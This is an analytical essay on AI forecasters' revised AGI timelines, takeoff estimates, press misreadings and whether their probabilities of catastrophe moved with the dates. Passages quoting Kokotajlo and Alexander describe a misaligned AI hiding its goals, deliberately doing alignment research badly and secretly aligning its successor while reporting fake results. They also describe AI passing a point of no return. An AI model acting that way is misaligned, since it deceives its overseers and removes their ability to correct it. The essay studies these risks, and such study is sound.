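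His other main reason was that the model assumes companies' supply of training data improves in step with their algorithms. Good data may be harder to get than that, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

His final distribution for an AC had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, up from 2062. He still gave a one-in-ten chance that AI would automate coding within about a year and a half, and the same chance that it would take almost 60 years or more. His median had moved a long way in 2025, but this range is so wide that most of the dates he thought plausible in April were still plausible in January.

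Kokotajlo moved his dates later because he mostly followed the model, which put an AC further away than his intuition did. He felt that an AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five years and how much better it had become at coding in the last one. He had some reason to trust this intuition, since he had written *What 2026 Looks Like* almost entirely without a model, but he decided it was probably wrong.

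He was unconvinced by most arguments that current methods had reached their limits, because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the previous ten years. The two he took more seriously were that AIs don't keep learning on the job as people do and that they need far more data than people do. He thought both problems might take only a few years to solve. He also thought that if companies trained AI on a much wider range of longer tasks, it might automate nearly all AI research even with both problems unsolved, and that the faster research would then soon deal with what was left.

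Kokotajlo was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's data. As far as he understood, METR had used more skilled people to time the longer tasks. METR's way of fitting its curve can also give an AI a shorter horizon when it gets strictly better at some tasks. He guessed that neither problem made a large difference. He was more worried that by 2027 the tasks would be too long and expensive for METR to keep measuring horizons, just when forecasters needed to know whether growth was accelerating.

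Horizons had already been growing faster since 2024, which could have been the start of that acceleration. Kokotajlo leaned toward attributing the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which companies had begun scaling up at about the same time, because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster and the theory of accelerating horizons doesn't apply to them. Companies couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it used most of their training budget, so he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not.

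He also tested how much his forecast depended on the shape of the curve. With steady growth and his other settings unchanged, the AC date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date became 2030. Using the recent trend instead of the long-run one therefore changed the date almost as much as removing acceleration did.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He put the chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 at about 9%, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 at about 6%. He still expected events to unfold roughly as in AI 2027, but a year or two later and with the leading company less far ahead of its rivals.

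Kokotajlo said he had private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he returned to it in one to three months. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should normally make some of that revision at once. His published median was probably a little later than all his information justified, though he also said he wanted to err on the side of caution. In 2026, the dates did move earlier.

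### A slower takeoff in the model than in the forecasts

Forecasters who agree on when AI will automate coding can still disagree about how soon superintelligence will follow. The time between the two affects how much safety research companies can do with very capable AIs and whether governments have time to respond. Lifland told AXRP that this interval lasts about a year in AI 2027.

With Lifland's settings, the new model's median takeoff is slower than the April model's. It gives a 38% chance that the step from an SC to superintelligence is at least as fast as the April median, compared with 50% in the April model. (The chance of a taste-only singularity is also 38%, but that is a separate estimate.) The new model also makes very slow takeoffs less likely. The April model held computing power fixed, so progress could stall if the feedback loop was too weak. In the new model, companies keep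 adding chips, so superintelligence can still arrive a few years later.

Both men expected a faster takeoff than the model did. These are the forecasts for the step from an AC to superintelligence.

| | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's settings | 26% | 43% | 5 years |
| Lifland's own view | 30% | 60% | 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's own view | – | – | 1.5 years |

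Lifland raised the model's chances of a fast takeoff mainly because it covers only software research. AI could also design better chips, help build more of them and automate other parts of the economy. These changes take longer than improving software but could make a large difference within a year or more, so he raised the chance of a takeoff under three years much more than the chance of one under a year. He also thought that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs fewer chips. He expected unknown mistakes in the model to point toward a slower takeoff, as they did for the AC date, but judged the reasons for a faster one stronger.

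These adjustments explain how Lifland's forecast could be later than his model's for an AC but earlier for AGI. With his settings, the model's AGI date was around mid-2036, more than five years after its AC date. In his own forecast, the two medians were only two and a half years apart. That is still longer than his two-year median for the time from an AC to superintelligence, even though AGI comes before superintelligence. This is possible because the gap between two medians can exceed the median gap when some outcomes have long delays.

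Kokotajlo shifted probability toward faster takeoffs for similar reasons, but he trusted this part of the model less than the part about timelines. He didn't expect much evidence about takeoff in the following year, and he thought the modelling approach mattered more than the exact inputs. The official takeoff figures therefore depend even more on judgement than the dates do.

Some of the inputs that bring an early SC in the model also make research accelerate more afterward. Among simulations in which an SC arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more strongly than in the April model, compared with 17% of all simulations.

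A later start may also slow takeoff because computing power would be growing more slowly by then. In the forum discussion, a reader noticed that changing how horizon growth accelerates also lengthened the time from an AC to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. A modeller tested this by delaying the AC in different ways. With nearly steady horizon growth, the AC arrived in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. With a longer doubling time instead, they arrived in December 2039 and February 2044. Takeoff took four years and two months both times, so the cause of the delay made no difference. The modeller thought the slower growth in computing power was the main reason takeoff was slower.

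In the model, a later AC also means a slower takeoff, but Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have far more computing power by the time it does. The first methods to succeed may also be very wasteful, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvements. If his doubt is right, a longer wait for an AC could lead to a faster takeoff.

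## Whether stated probabilities of catastrophe moved with the dates

### A later AGI reported as a later extinction

Some critics and newspapers treated the new dates as news about human survival. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was somewhat slower than in AI 2027, the AI critic Gary Marcus told readers in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that they could "rest more easily". He added that even Kokotajlo now doubted that AGI would arrive this decade, which was fair, since Kokotajlo had just put his date at around 2030. Marcus also said that AGI was never going to arrive in Donald Trump's second term, but that doesn't follow from anything Kokotajlo wrote. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a median around 2030 leaves a considerable chance of AGI before then.

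When the scenario came out, Marcus argued that the future was very unlikely to go exactly as it described, and its authors agree. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop, and that is only one of its details. But a p(doom) is the total probability of all the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can therefore expect the story to be wrong in most of its details, move its date by several years, and still have a high p(doom).

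Marcus's larger complaint was that American policy and investment had come to depend on AGI arriving soon. The forecast dates matter to that complaint whether or not the risk estimates change.

More newspapers covered the story in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner used the same headline without the word "Leading", and its article begins with Kokotajlo rolling back his "timeline for AI doom". The date he had moved was for AI that can code on its own. Further down, the article reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for the destruction of humanity.

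The headline is defensible as a claim about when the story's ending would happen. In the race ending, the killing comes about two and a half years after superintelligence, so if superintelligence arrives in 2034 and everything after it takes just as long, the killing moves to 2036 or 2037. That delay doesn't make the ending less likely.

In its correction, AI Futures Project named The Guardian, The Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and found fault with The Washington Post. Most of the articles had compared the year the team had previously considered most likely (the mode) with a date from its new model. The team admitted that this was an easy mistake because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes.

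The papers had also mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's. The site opened with Lifland's parameters, which give later dates, though its explanation did name Lifland. The team has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default. That month, Kokotajlo forecast an Automated Coder (AC) in late 2029 and superintelligence about a year and a half later, which suggests a date around 2031. His AGI median had moved by about two and a half years since April, but a reader comparing 2027 with 2034 would have counted seven.

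The correction and the new model both dealt with dates. The model forecasts when AI will reach each milestone, and the fact that it gives no date for extinction doesn't show that its authors think extinction is less likely.

### Risk figures and the dates beside them

Checking whether a forecaster's risk estimate moved requires figures from before and after the revisions, with matching definitions. The table lists dated risk estimates beside the same person's median AGI date at the time, or the closest available figure.

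| Forecaster | When | Probability | Of what | AGI median at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2024 | 70% | Advanced AI destroys humanity or does it catastrophic harm | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 70% | A "doomsday" like the one in AI 2027 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | By March 2026 | 70% | "All humans dead or something similarly bad", if current trends continue | December 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | 70% | AI "going horribly wrong", or human extinction, in a podcast's description of his view | End of 2028, for full automation of AI research |
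| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Over 50% | AIs turn on us, under current conditions | As above |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | About 15% | Total catastrophe, given an internationally agreed slowdown | As above |
| Alexander | April 2025 | 20% | A "doomsday" like the one in AI 2027 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs that humans couldn't stop want to eliminate humanity | 2034 |
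| Alexander | June 2026 | 44% | The same, or another permanent loss of human potential | 2034 |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Late 2026 or early 2027, for "powerful AI" |

Nobody in the table changed their headline figure. Kokotajlo and Alexander each gave the same one before and after the 2025 revisions. Kokotajlo's 15% and Alexander's 44% answer different questions from their usual figures, so they aren't revisions. The table has only one entry for Amodei and none for Lifland, Larsen or Greenblatt, whose estimates may or may not have changed.

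The table also has no risk figure from before December 2022, when Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2029 to 2027. Such a figure would help show whether his probability of catastrophe rose when his dates got earlier.

### Kokotajlo's 70%

Kokotajlo's widely repeated probability of catastrophe comes from an interview he gave The New York Times in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. In the same interview, he said he believed the industry would reach AGI by 2027. Many people therefore learned the date and the probability together, which may be why they later expected a change in one to change the other.

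When Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 in April 2025, he and Alexander discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to one listener's notes, Kokotajlo gave a p(doom) of 70% and Alexander, who called himself the most optimistic of the authors, gave 20%. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2028 since the newspaper interview.

He gave the same number on the American satirical programme The Daily Show. According to Telecom Live's *AI could lead to human extinction in just 5 years*, he put a 70% chance on "all humans dead or something similarly bad" if current trends continue unchecked. Asked to clarify, he replied, "Correct. Extinction." His first answer was broader, because "something similarly bad" could leave people alive.

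An AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo Puts 70% Probability on AI-Caused Human Extinction* (2026), repeated the exchange on 27 March and described the interview as recent. Its full headline added "by 2029", a deadline that the original estimate did not have. Kokotajlo could not have meant this. His median date for AGI in January was December 2030, so he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. Even if AGI were certain to kill everyone on arrival, the chance of extinction by then would be below 50%.

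By 13 July 2026, the 70% figure had appeared on another popular podcast, in The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). In the episode's title, it is the chance of AI "going horribly wrong"; in the description, it is the chance of human extinction. The producers seem to have treated these as the same claim, though the first is broader.

The repetitions make it likely that Kokotajlo's estimate stayed near 70%, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A statement from between November 2025 and March 2026, when his AGI date was at its latest, would be the most useful. Only the Daily Show interview might fit, and its date comes from an AI-generated page. By July 2026 he expected early dates again, telling Rodriguez and Cox that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. A figure from July therefore wouldn't show whether his probability had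 dipped over the winter and then recovered.

In that interview he also said it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AIs would turn on us, which is as consistent with 55% as with 70%.

There is some doubt, too, about what the 70% is conditional on. On The Daily Show it applied to a world in which current trends continue, and the Turkish newspaper Sözcü likewise reported it as the risk on the present course. The alternative he has in mind is AI 2040: Plan A, his team's 2026 proposal for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Its authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk under it at about 15%. If the 70% applies to every future without Plan A, his overall risk is:

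with a 5% chance of Plan A: 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 67%

with a 20% chance of Plan A: 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 59%

If the 70% is already his overall risk, the same arithmetic in reverse gives a risk of 73% to 84% without Plan A. The two readings differ by at least several points, and interviewers rarely ask which one he means, so he could keep saying "70%" even if his views had changed moderately.

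### Alexander's 20% and 44%

Alexander gave much more detailed numbers in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In his most likely scenario, it arrives in 2031. For these dates, he assumes no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research.

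His risk estimate starts from a "point of no return" rather than from AGI. After that point, humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI would also have to be able to survive without people by running its own power plants and data centres. He thinks this point has a 50% chance of coming within ten years of AGI and a 25% chance of coming within three.

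If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would give a 50% chance that the first AIs past this point want to eliminate humanity. Given the work companies actually do, he lowers this to 20%. If those AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits what humanity can achieve. AIs might have partly wrong goals, a regime with abhorrent values might control them, or a war or an engineered disease might occur during the development of superintelligence.

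total = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander doesn't add these up himself. He calls the 20% his p(doom), and other people compare it with Kokotajlo's 70%. That comparison exaggerates their disagreement if Kokotajlo's figure includes outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction. On a broad definition, Alexander is at 44%, and the difference falls from 50 points to about 26.

He may also be less worried than some of his co-authors about one of the outcomes in the 30%, that people use AI to seize power. He argues that a chief executive who tried this would need help from safety researchers and security staff, and that conspiracies on this scale are rare and hard to hide. He finds a seizure of power by a government more frightening, but thinks that even then a dictator with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have little reason to be cruel. In 2025, the AI Futures team's guesses for the chance of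 a chief executive becoming dictator, assuming AIs don't take over, ranged from 2% to 20%.

Dates would enter Alexander's reasoning at the step from 50% to 20%. That step depends on whether the least capable AI that could solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend, comes before the least capable AI that could bring about the point of no return. If the alignment-solving AI comes first, it can make later systems safe. Alexander thinks it might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies to do the equivalent of centuries of work.

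He also gives reasons for doubt. Alignment research is partly philosophical and its results are hard to score, so AI companies may find it harder to train AIs to do it than to do other work. An AI with the wrong goals might also deliberately do the research badly. He answers that such an AI would want to align its successor to its own goals, so it would need to do the research well in secret while giving people fake results. He thinks people would be more likely to catch that.

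None of these arguments refers to a calendar year. If both kinds of AI arrive three years later than expected, they still arrive in the same order. A later date would change this part of Alexander's estimate only if the cause of the delay affected one kind of AI more than the other, or if people used the extra years to make alignment easier.

Alexander writes that he hasn't changed his mind since AI 2027, but his own date may have moved. He quotes his median from that time as "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and it is now 2034, at the far end of that range or just past it. He also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's current timelines and sides with Lifland's dates over Kokotajlo's. Lifland's AGI median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026, and deferring to him would normally have made Alexander's date a little later too. If his date did move,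 his p(doom) still stayed at 20%.

That figure is easy to confuse with another 20% from the same period. At the launch of AI 2027, Alexander said there was only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as in the scenario. This second estimate is about speed, so it could have fallen to 5% by the end of 2025 without affecting his estimate of how AI will turn out.

### Why Alexander kept his number

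In 2026, Alexander considered lowering his p(doom) because he had come to think a pause was realistic. He now gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He reasons that if such a pause removed the danger, his p(doom) should fall from 20% to 12% (0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12).

He had two reasons for not doing this. A pause is more likely in worlds that were already going well, so a large part of its 40% probability falls in worlds with less risk to remove. A pause also mostly postpones the danger, perhaps by centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay".

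He then admits his real estimates are probably a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it with the possibility of one. He rounds both to 20% because people mock a figure like 18% for being too precise. He also wonders whether he is too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

This is unusually frank, and it affects how to read other people's estimates. Nearly all published probabilities of catastrophe are multiples of five or ten, so a forecaster who thinks two more years of preparation would lower the risk by three percentage points could not show this in round numbers. An unchanged p(doom) therefore rules out, at most, a large change in the forecaster's view.

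Alexander's p(doom) also leaves out the other risks that accumulate during a delay. He guesses that over a 30-year pause, there would be a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons, and 5% through social decline. Together these come to about 14%, not far below his risk from AI. He still thinks a pause would probably be worth it, especially one of about five years. By his numbers, delaying AGI could reduce the total risk to humanity by less than it reduces the risk from AI.

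### Early dates with a lower figure

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected advanced AI sooner than Kokotajlo did in 2025, but stated a much lower risk. Amodei told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (*AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Anthropic was then still predicting "powerful AI" for late 2026 or early 2027, while Kokotajlo's AGI median was the end of 2029.

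Amodei's dates were earlier than Kokotajlo's but his probability of catastrophe was lower, which suggests that early dates were not what made people pessimistic. His definition of catastrophe sounds at least as broad as Kokotajlo's, so different definitions probably don't explain the gap. More likely, they disagree about what happens once very capable AI exists, including how well companies can control it. People who put the risk at 70% might also be less willing to run an AI company, so the people who do run one would tend to give lower figures.

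Other people's accounts of Amodei's 25% have made it more specific. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios' account of the interview mentions neither extinction nor a deadline. Things could go really, really badly in many ways that leave most people alive, so Amodei's probability of extinction may be well below 25%.

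The institute then compares his figure with its expert panel's estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The panel was answering a different question, about an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population by a fixed date. The deadline makes a big difference, since the same experts, using the same definition, gave 0.3% for 2030 and 5% for 2100.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. This could be consistent with Amodei's 25%, because extinction is a narrower outcome and ten years is a short time. The two figures are therefore very weak evidence of whether worry inside Anthropic rose or fell during the year.

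A rough calculation with Alexander's numbers shows how much a deadline can change a risk estimate. The world would reach the point of no return by the end of 2030 only if AGI came very soon and the gap after it was short. He gives AGI by 2027 a 25% chance, and a gap of under three years another 25%. If these are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Including cases where AGI comes a little later but the gap is even shorter raises that to 7% or 8%. A fifth of that, for AIs that want to eliminate humanity, is about 1.5%. Someone with a 20% p(doom) could therefore put the risk by 2030 at under 2% without contradiction.

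Estimates with a deadline should respond most to new dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading language models to predict catastrophes, and their median estimate for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. The estimate rose by a factor of 1.42 when it was conditional on faster AI progress over the next six months, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast. These numbers don't measure the actual risk, but the increase makes sense because faster progress brings more of the danger inside the deadline.

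The figures from Kokotajlo, Alexander and Amodei in the table have no deadline, so moving an AGI forecast from 2028 to 2030 doesn't push any of the danger outside the period they cover.

### Lifland, Larsen and Greenblatt

Lifland's p(doom) would be the most useful to compare over time, because his AGI median moved further than Kokotajlo's. If Alexander was right to call himself the most optimistic of the AI 2027 authors, Lifland and Larsen both had a p(doom) above 20% in April 2025, which still leaves a wide range.

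Lifland's comments to AXRP are consistent with a high estimate. He said that on large questions such as misalignment, the team tried to write what it thought most likely, and in AI 2027 the leading company's AIs do become misaligned. He also said that the authors put different probabilities on the slowdown ending going well, but he thought they would all agree that the people in that ending couldn't be very confident of success. However, he was describing the team's view of its own story in a 2026 interview, so his comments can't show whether his estimate changed after his dates did.

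Larsen led the work on Plan A. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a law and security outlet, that Larsen's median for superintelligence was 2030 and that the scenario uses that year for what would happen without a deal. Kokotajlo himself expected superintelligence sooner. The Effective Altruism Forum's *ai 2040 plan a thread* also lists Greenblatt and Lifland as authors. People who help write a plan to delay superintelligence by about a decade presumably think the default path is dangerous, but they could support the plan just as sincerely with a p(doom) of 25% as with one of 70%.

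In 2025, Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research before 2029 by much more than his probability for 2033. If he thinks very early automation is especially dangerous, his risk estimate should have fallen by more than the small change in the 2033 figure suggests, but it should hardly have changed if he thinks the danger is about the same whenever automation comes.

A forecaster who didn't announce a new risk estimate may still have changed it. All three published detailed explanations of their dates because their models and the benchmarks they followed gave them something new to explain. A change of a few points in p(doom) would have had no new model behind it, and they might not have thought it worth announcing. The AI Futures Project's public list of past forecasts, which goes back to 2018, covers AGI medians but not risk. Kokotajlo has repeated his 70% estimate, but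 that doesn't prove he reconsidered it each time. Interviewers ask him about it because it is famous, and his answer in a television interview may summarize what he worked out years before.

### How they connect time and danger

Alexander and Kokotajlo both gave reasons why a later date need not bring a lower risk, and both also think that time can help.

Alexander objects to lowering the estimated probability of catastrophe because of delay alone. In the same passage, he says that longer timelines make both pauses and successful alignment work more likely, so he expects some benefit from a later AGI, provided that people use the time.

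Kokotajlo ties the danger to speed. The summary of his interview with Rodriguez in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains why he thinks people will probably lose control of AI if the race continues. Companies would be moving too quickly, with systems they barely understood, and nobody could follow the work those systems did. These reasons concern the months after AI begins to automate research, so they would apply to a race that starts in 2030 as much as to one that starts in 2027.

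He told Rodriguez that he thinks those months would be too few because a capable AI with the wrong goals could realise that it has them and hide them until it no longer needs to. Researchers then wouldn't have the quick feedback that lets engineers fix most faults. He also said the systems' design might change several times on the way to superintelligence, and each change could force a company to stop and repeat its training. He expected the work to take more than a year and said a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone.

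This helps to explain why he kept his 70% estimate when he revised his dates. In January 2026, his median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was still only a year and a half, compared with about a year in AI 2027. If alignment needs many years of careful work, an extra six months during the most dangerous period changes little, and the years before that period help only if researchers can solve much of the problem on weaker systems.

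Political news could change his risk estimate more than news about benchmarks. He told Lawfare he was encouraged that a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. According to Lawfare's introduction to the episode, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. Raising that estimate from 10% to 20% would lower his overall risk estimate by five to seven percentage points, depending on what he means by the 70%, even if his AGI forecast didn't change.

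## How far a later date should lower the probability of catastrophe

In September 2022, Lifland asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum how much the danger from AI depends on when AGI arrives (elifland, 2022, *Forecasting thread*). He noted that earlier surveys had covered dates or risk, but he knew of none that covered how the risk varies with the date. He added a poll and posted his own answer.

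| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if so |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 50.45%, close to Lifland's initial overall estimate of about 50%.

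His estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls slowly as the date of AGI gets later. If he had learned for certain that AGI would come in the 2030s rather than the late 2020s, he would have lowered his estimate by five percentage points. He called the answer exploratory and the numbers a very rough translation of his intuitions, so the slow decline matters more than any single figure.

### Why Lifland's estimates fall slowly

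Lifland divided his 50% chance of success according to how people might succeed, and then asked what extra time would do in each case.

He gave a 10% chance that alignment would be fairly easy, so that common-sense precautions would be enough. The date hardly matters in that case, though a very early arrival might hurt a little.

He gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem through hard technical work, probably using weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, without much government help. He thought extra years would matter most for this outcome, because they would allow more research and give the field time to train more people. But he thought that, on some assumptions, a longer wait for AGI could leave researchers with less time to work with strong systems.

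The remaining 20% was for equally hard technical work with strong support from governance and coordination. Here, people slow AI down while it is useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. Lifland wasn't sure whether a later date would make this more or less likely. Extra years would probably bring more alarming incidents, which could persuade people to cooperate. But the companies or countries leading the race by then might not care about alignment at all. He guessed that the overall effect was slightly positive.

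### Other answers in the thread

The poll's respondents included several people who later published timelines or commented on them. Katja Grace, in the table's last column, runs surveys of AI researchers.

| AGI arrives | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 75% | 41% | 11% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 8% |
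| After 2060 | 45% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Risk estimates differed much more between people than between neighbouring periods. Grace gave a lower risk for AGI arriving in the late 2020s than Greenblatt gave for AGI arriving after 2060. Most voters gave lower risks for later dates, but two gave higher ones, and neither explained why in the thread. One of them put the risk at 36% for arrival in the late 2020s and 63% for arrival after 2060.

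Kokotajlo's estimates fall the most in percentage points. In a comment that is evidently his, he wrote that his overall p(doom) would be below 50% if he shared the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then expected transformative AI around 2040. He therefore thought dates mattered a great deal, at least when they differed by more than a decade. He was fairly confident that the risk was very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure of the risk if it came late.

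In the same comment, Kokotajlo explains why his last two figures were higher than he had expected. If AGI arrives in 2042, it may be because Cotra was right that it is hard to build. It may also be because something strange happened, such as a frightening accident in 2025 that led to a 15-year ban, until North Korea built AGI anyway. Kokotajlo thought this second world more dangerous than the one Cotra expected, because AGI would be cheaper to build and takeoff would be faster.

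The risk conditional on a given arrival date therefore reflects both the effect of time and whatever would have caused AGI to arrive then. A forecaster can't assume that four more years would lower the risk by the difference between two rows of the table, because the rows describe worlds that differ in more than the date.

Kokotajlo's answers also imply a minimum for his overall estimate before 2023. He gave more than a 50% chance of AGI before 2030, and put the risk of catastrophe at 90% if that happened and at least 50% if AGI came later. If AGI was certain to arrive eventually, his overall estimate was at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. That December his AGI median moved from 2029 to 2027, but his estimate in 2024 was still 70%, so the earlier date doesn't seem to have raised it.

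### A four-year delay in numbers

The two forecasts below are invented. Their medians, mid-2031 and the start of 2035, are close to the AGI medians Lifland gave in April 2025 and January 2026.

| AGI arrives | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Lifland's 2022 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 35% | 40% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 8% | 12% | 45% |

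Multiplying and adding as before gives the total risk:

earlier forecast: 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0.45 = 55.9%

later forecast: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.55 + 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.45 = 54.4%

A delay of almost four years lowers the total probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, because the later forecast moves 15 points of probability from the 2020s to later periods that Lifland considered nearly as dangerous.

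Even a much larger change in dates has a modest effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Lifland's own arrival probabilities in 2022 had a median of about 2050 and gave a total risk of about 50%. Replacing them with the earlier forecast brings the median forward by 19 years but adds only about five percentage points of risk.

The delay has a small effect whichever forecaster's conditional risks go into the formula. With Kokotajlo's, it lowers the total from 76.8% to 72%. With Greenblatt's, the total falls from 44% to 41.1%, and with Grace's, from 10.5% to 9.9%. All four sets of numbers date from 2022, and these people may have changed their minds since. But a four-year delay would have a large effect only if their conditional risks now fell much more steeply with time than the 2022 numbers do.

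### Estimates with a deadline

The total risk is hardly lower in the later forecast, but the part that comes from AGI arriving before 2030 falls by a third, from 27 points to 18. Anyone who cares mainly about the next few years should be considerably less worried after such a revision.

The same delay therefore has a larger effect on an estimate with an early deadline. The next table assumes that any catastrophe happens soon after AGI arrives.

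| Catastrophe before | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| 2040 | 46.3% | 40% | 14% |
| 2060 | 52.3% | 49% | 6% |
| No deadline | 55.9% | 54.4% | 3% |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described how a risk estimate should change as evidence comes in. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of AGI by a deadline and a 50% chance of catastrophe by then if it arrives. Their estimate of the risk by the deadline is 20%. If AGI later looks certain to arrive in time, the estimate rises to 50%, and if it looks certain not to, the estimate falls to zero. The average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20%, so the person has no reason to raise the estimate in advance.

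Carlsmith adds that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. In the example, the estimate has a 40% chance of rising to two and a half times its current value, which is the most the rule allows. A forecaster whose dated estimate moves a lot with timeline news isn't necessarily inconsistent, but one who expects, on average, to become more worried should be more worried already.

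The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also estimated how the risk of catastrophe by a given date depends on the speed of AI progress. A catastrophe is again defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

| Catastrophe by | Overall | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
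| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the risks by 2050 and by 2100 are each five times as high.

The gap between the experts' estimates for the two scenarios stays wide through 2100. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the gap should nearly close by then, because AI would have had another 70 years to catch up. The experts may think speed itself is dangerous, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They may also take slow progress to 2030 as a sign that AI won't become very capable this century. We can't tell these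 explanations apart from the published medians, and the two scenarios differ by far more than a four-year delay.

### When the fall would be larger

A short delay lowers the total risk substantially if conditional risk drops steeply with time. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, 30% in the 2030s, 10% from 2040 to 2060 and 5% after that. With the same two forecasts, the total falls from 39.1% to 32.4%, more than four times the fall with Lifland's numbers. These estimates might suit someone who thinks alignment researchers are making good progress and need about another decade.

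Doubt about whether AGI will ever arrive also lowers the probability of catastrophe. If the evidence for a later date also led the forecaster to put a 10% chance on AGI never arriving, taken evenly from all four periods, the total using Lifland's risks would be 49% instead of 54.4%, a drop more than three times as large as the one from the delay. The 2025 revisions could have lowered Kokotajlo's risk only slightly in this way, because in January 2026 he still gave only about a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

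A later date lowers the risk more if researchers make faster progress on alignment in the meantime. An entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy tried to model this as a race. It started from a 2021 model by Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe without accounting for when they happen. The entry gave each step a duration, added the possibility that researchers solve alignment first, and simulated the race thousands of times with inputs from a survey of people concerned about AI risk. The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

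That is a fall of almost a third, but it measures the effect of including the race at all, not the effect of a few more years. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the whole danger, which its creator thought was probably unrealistic.

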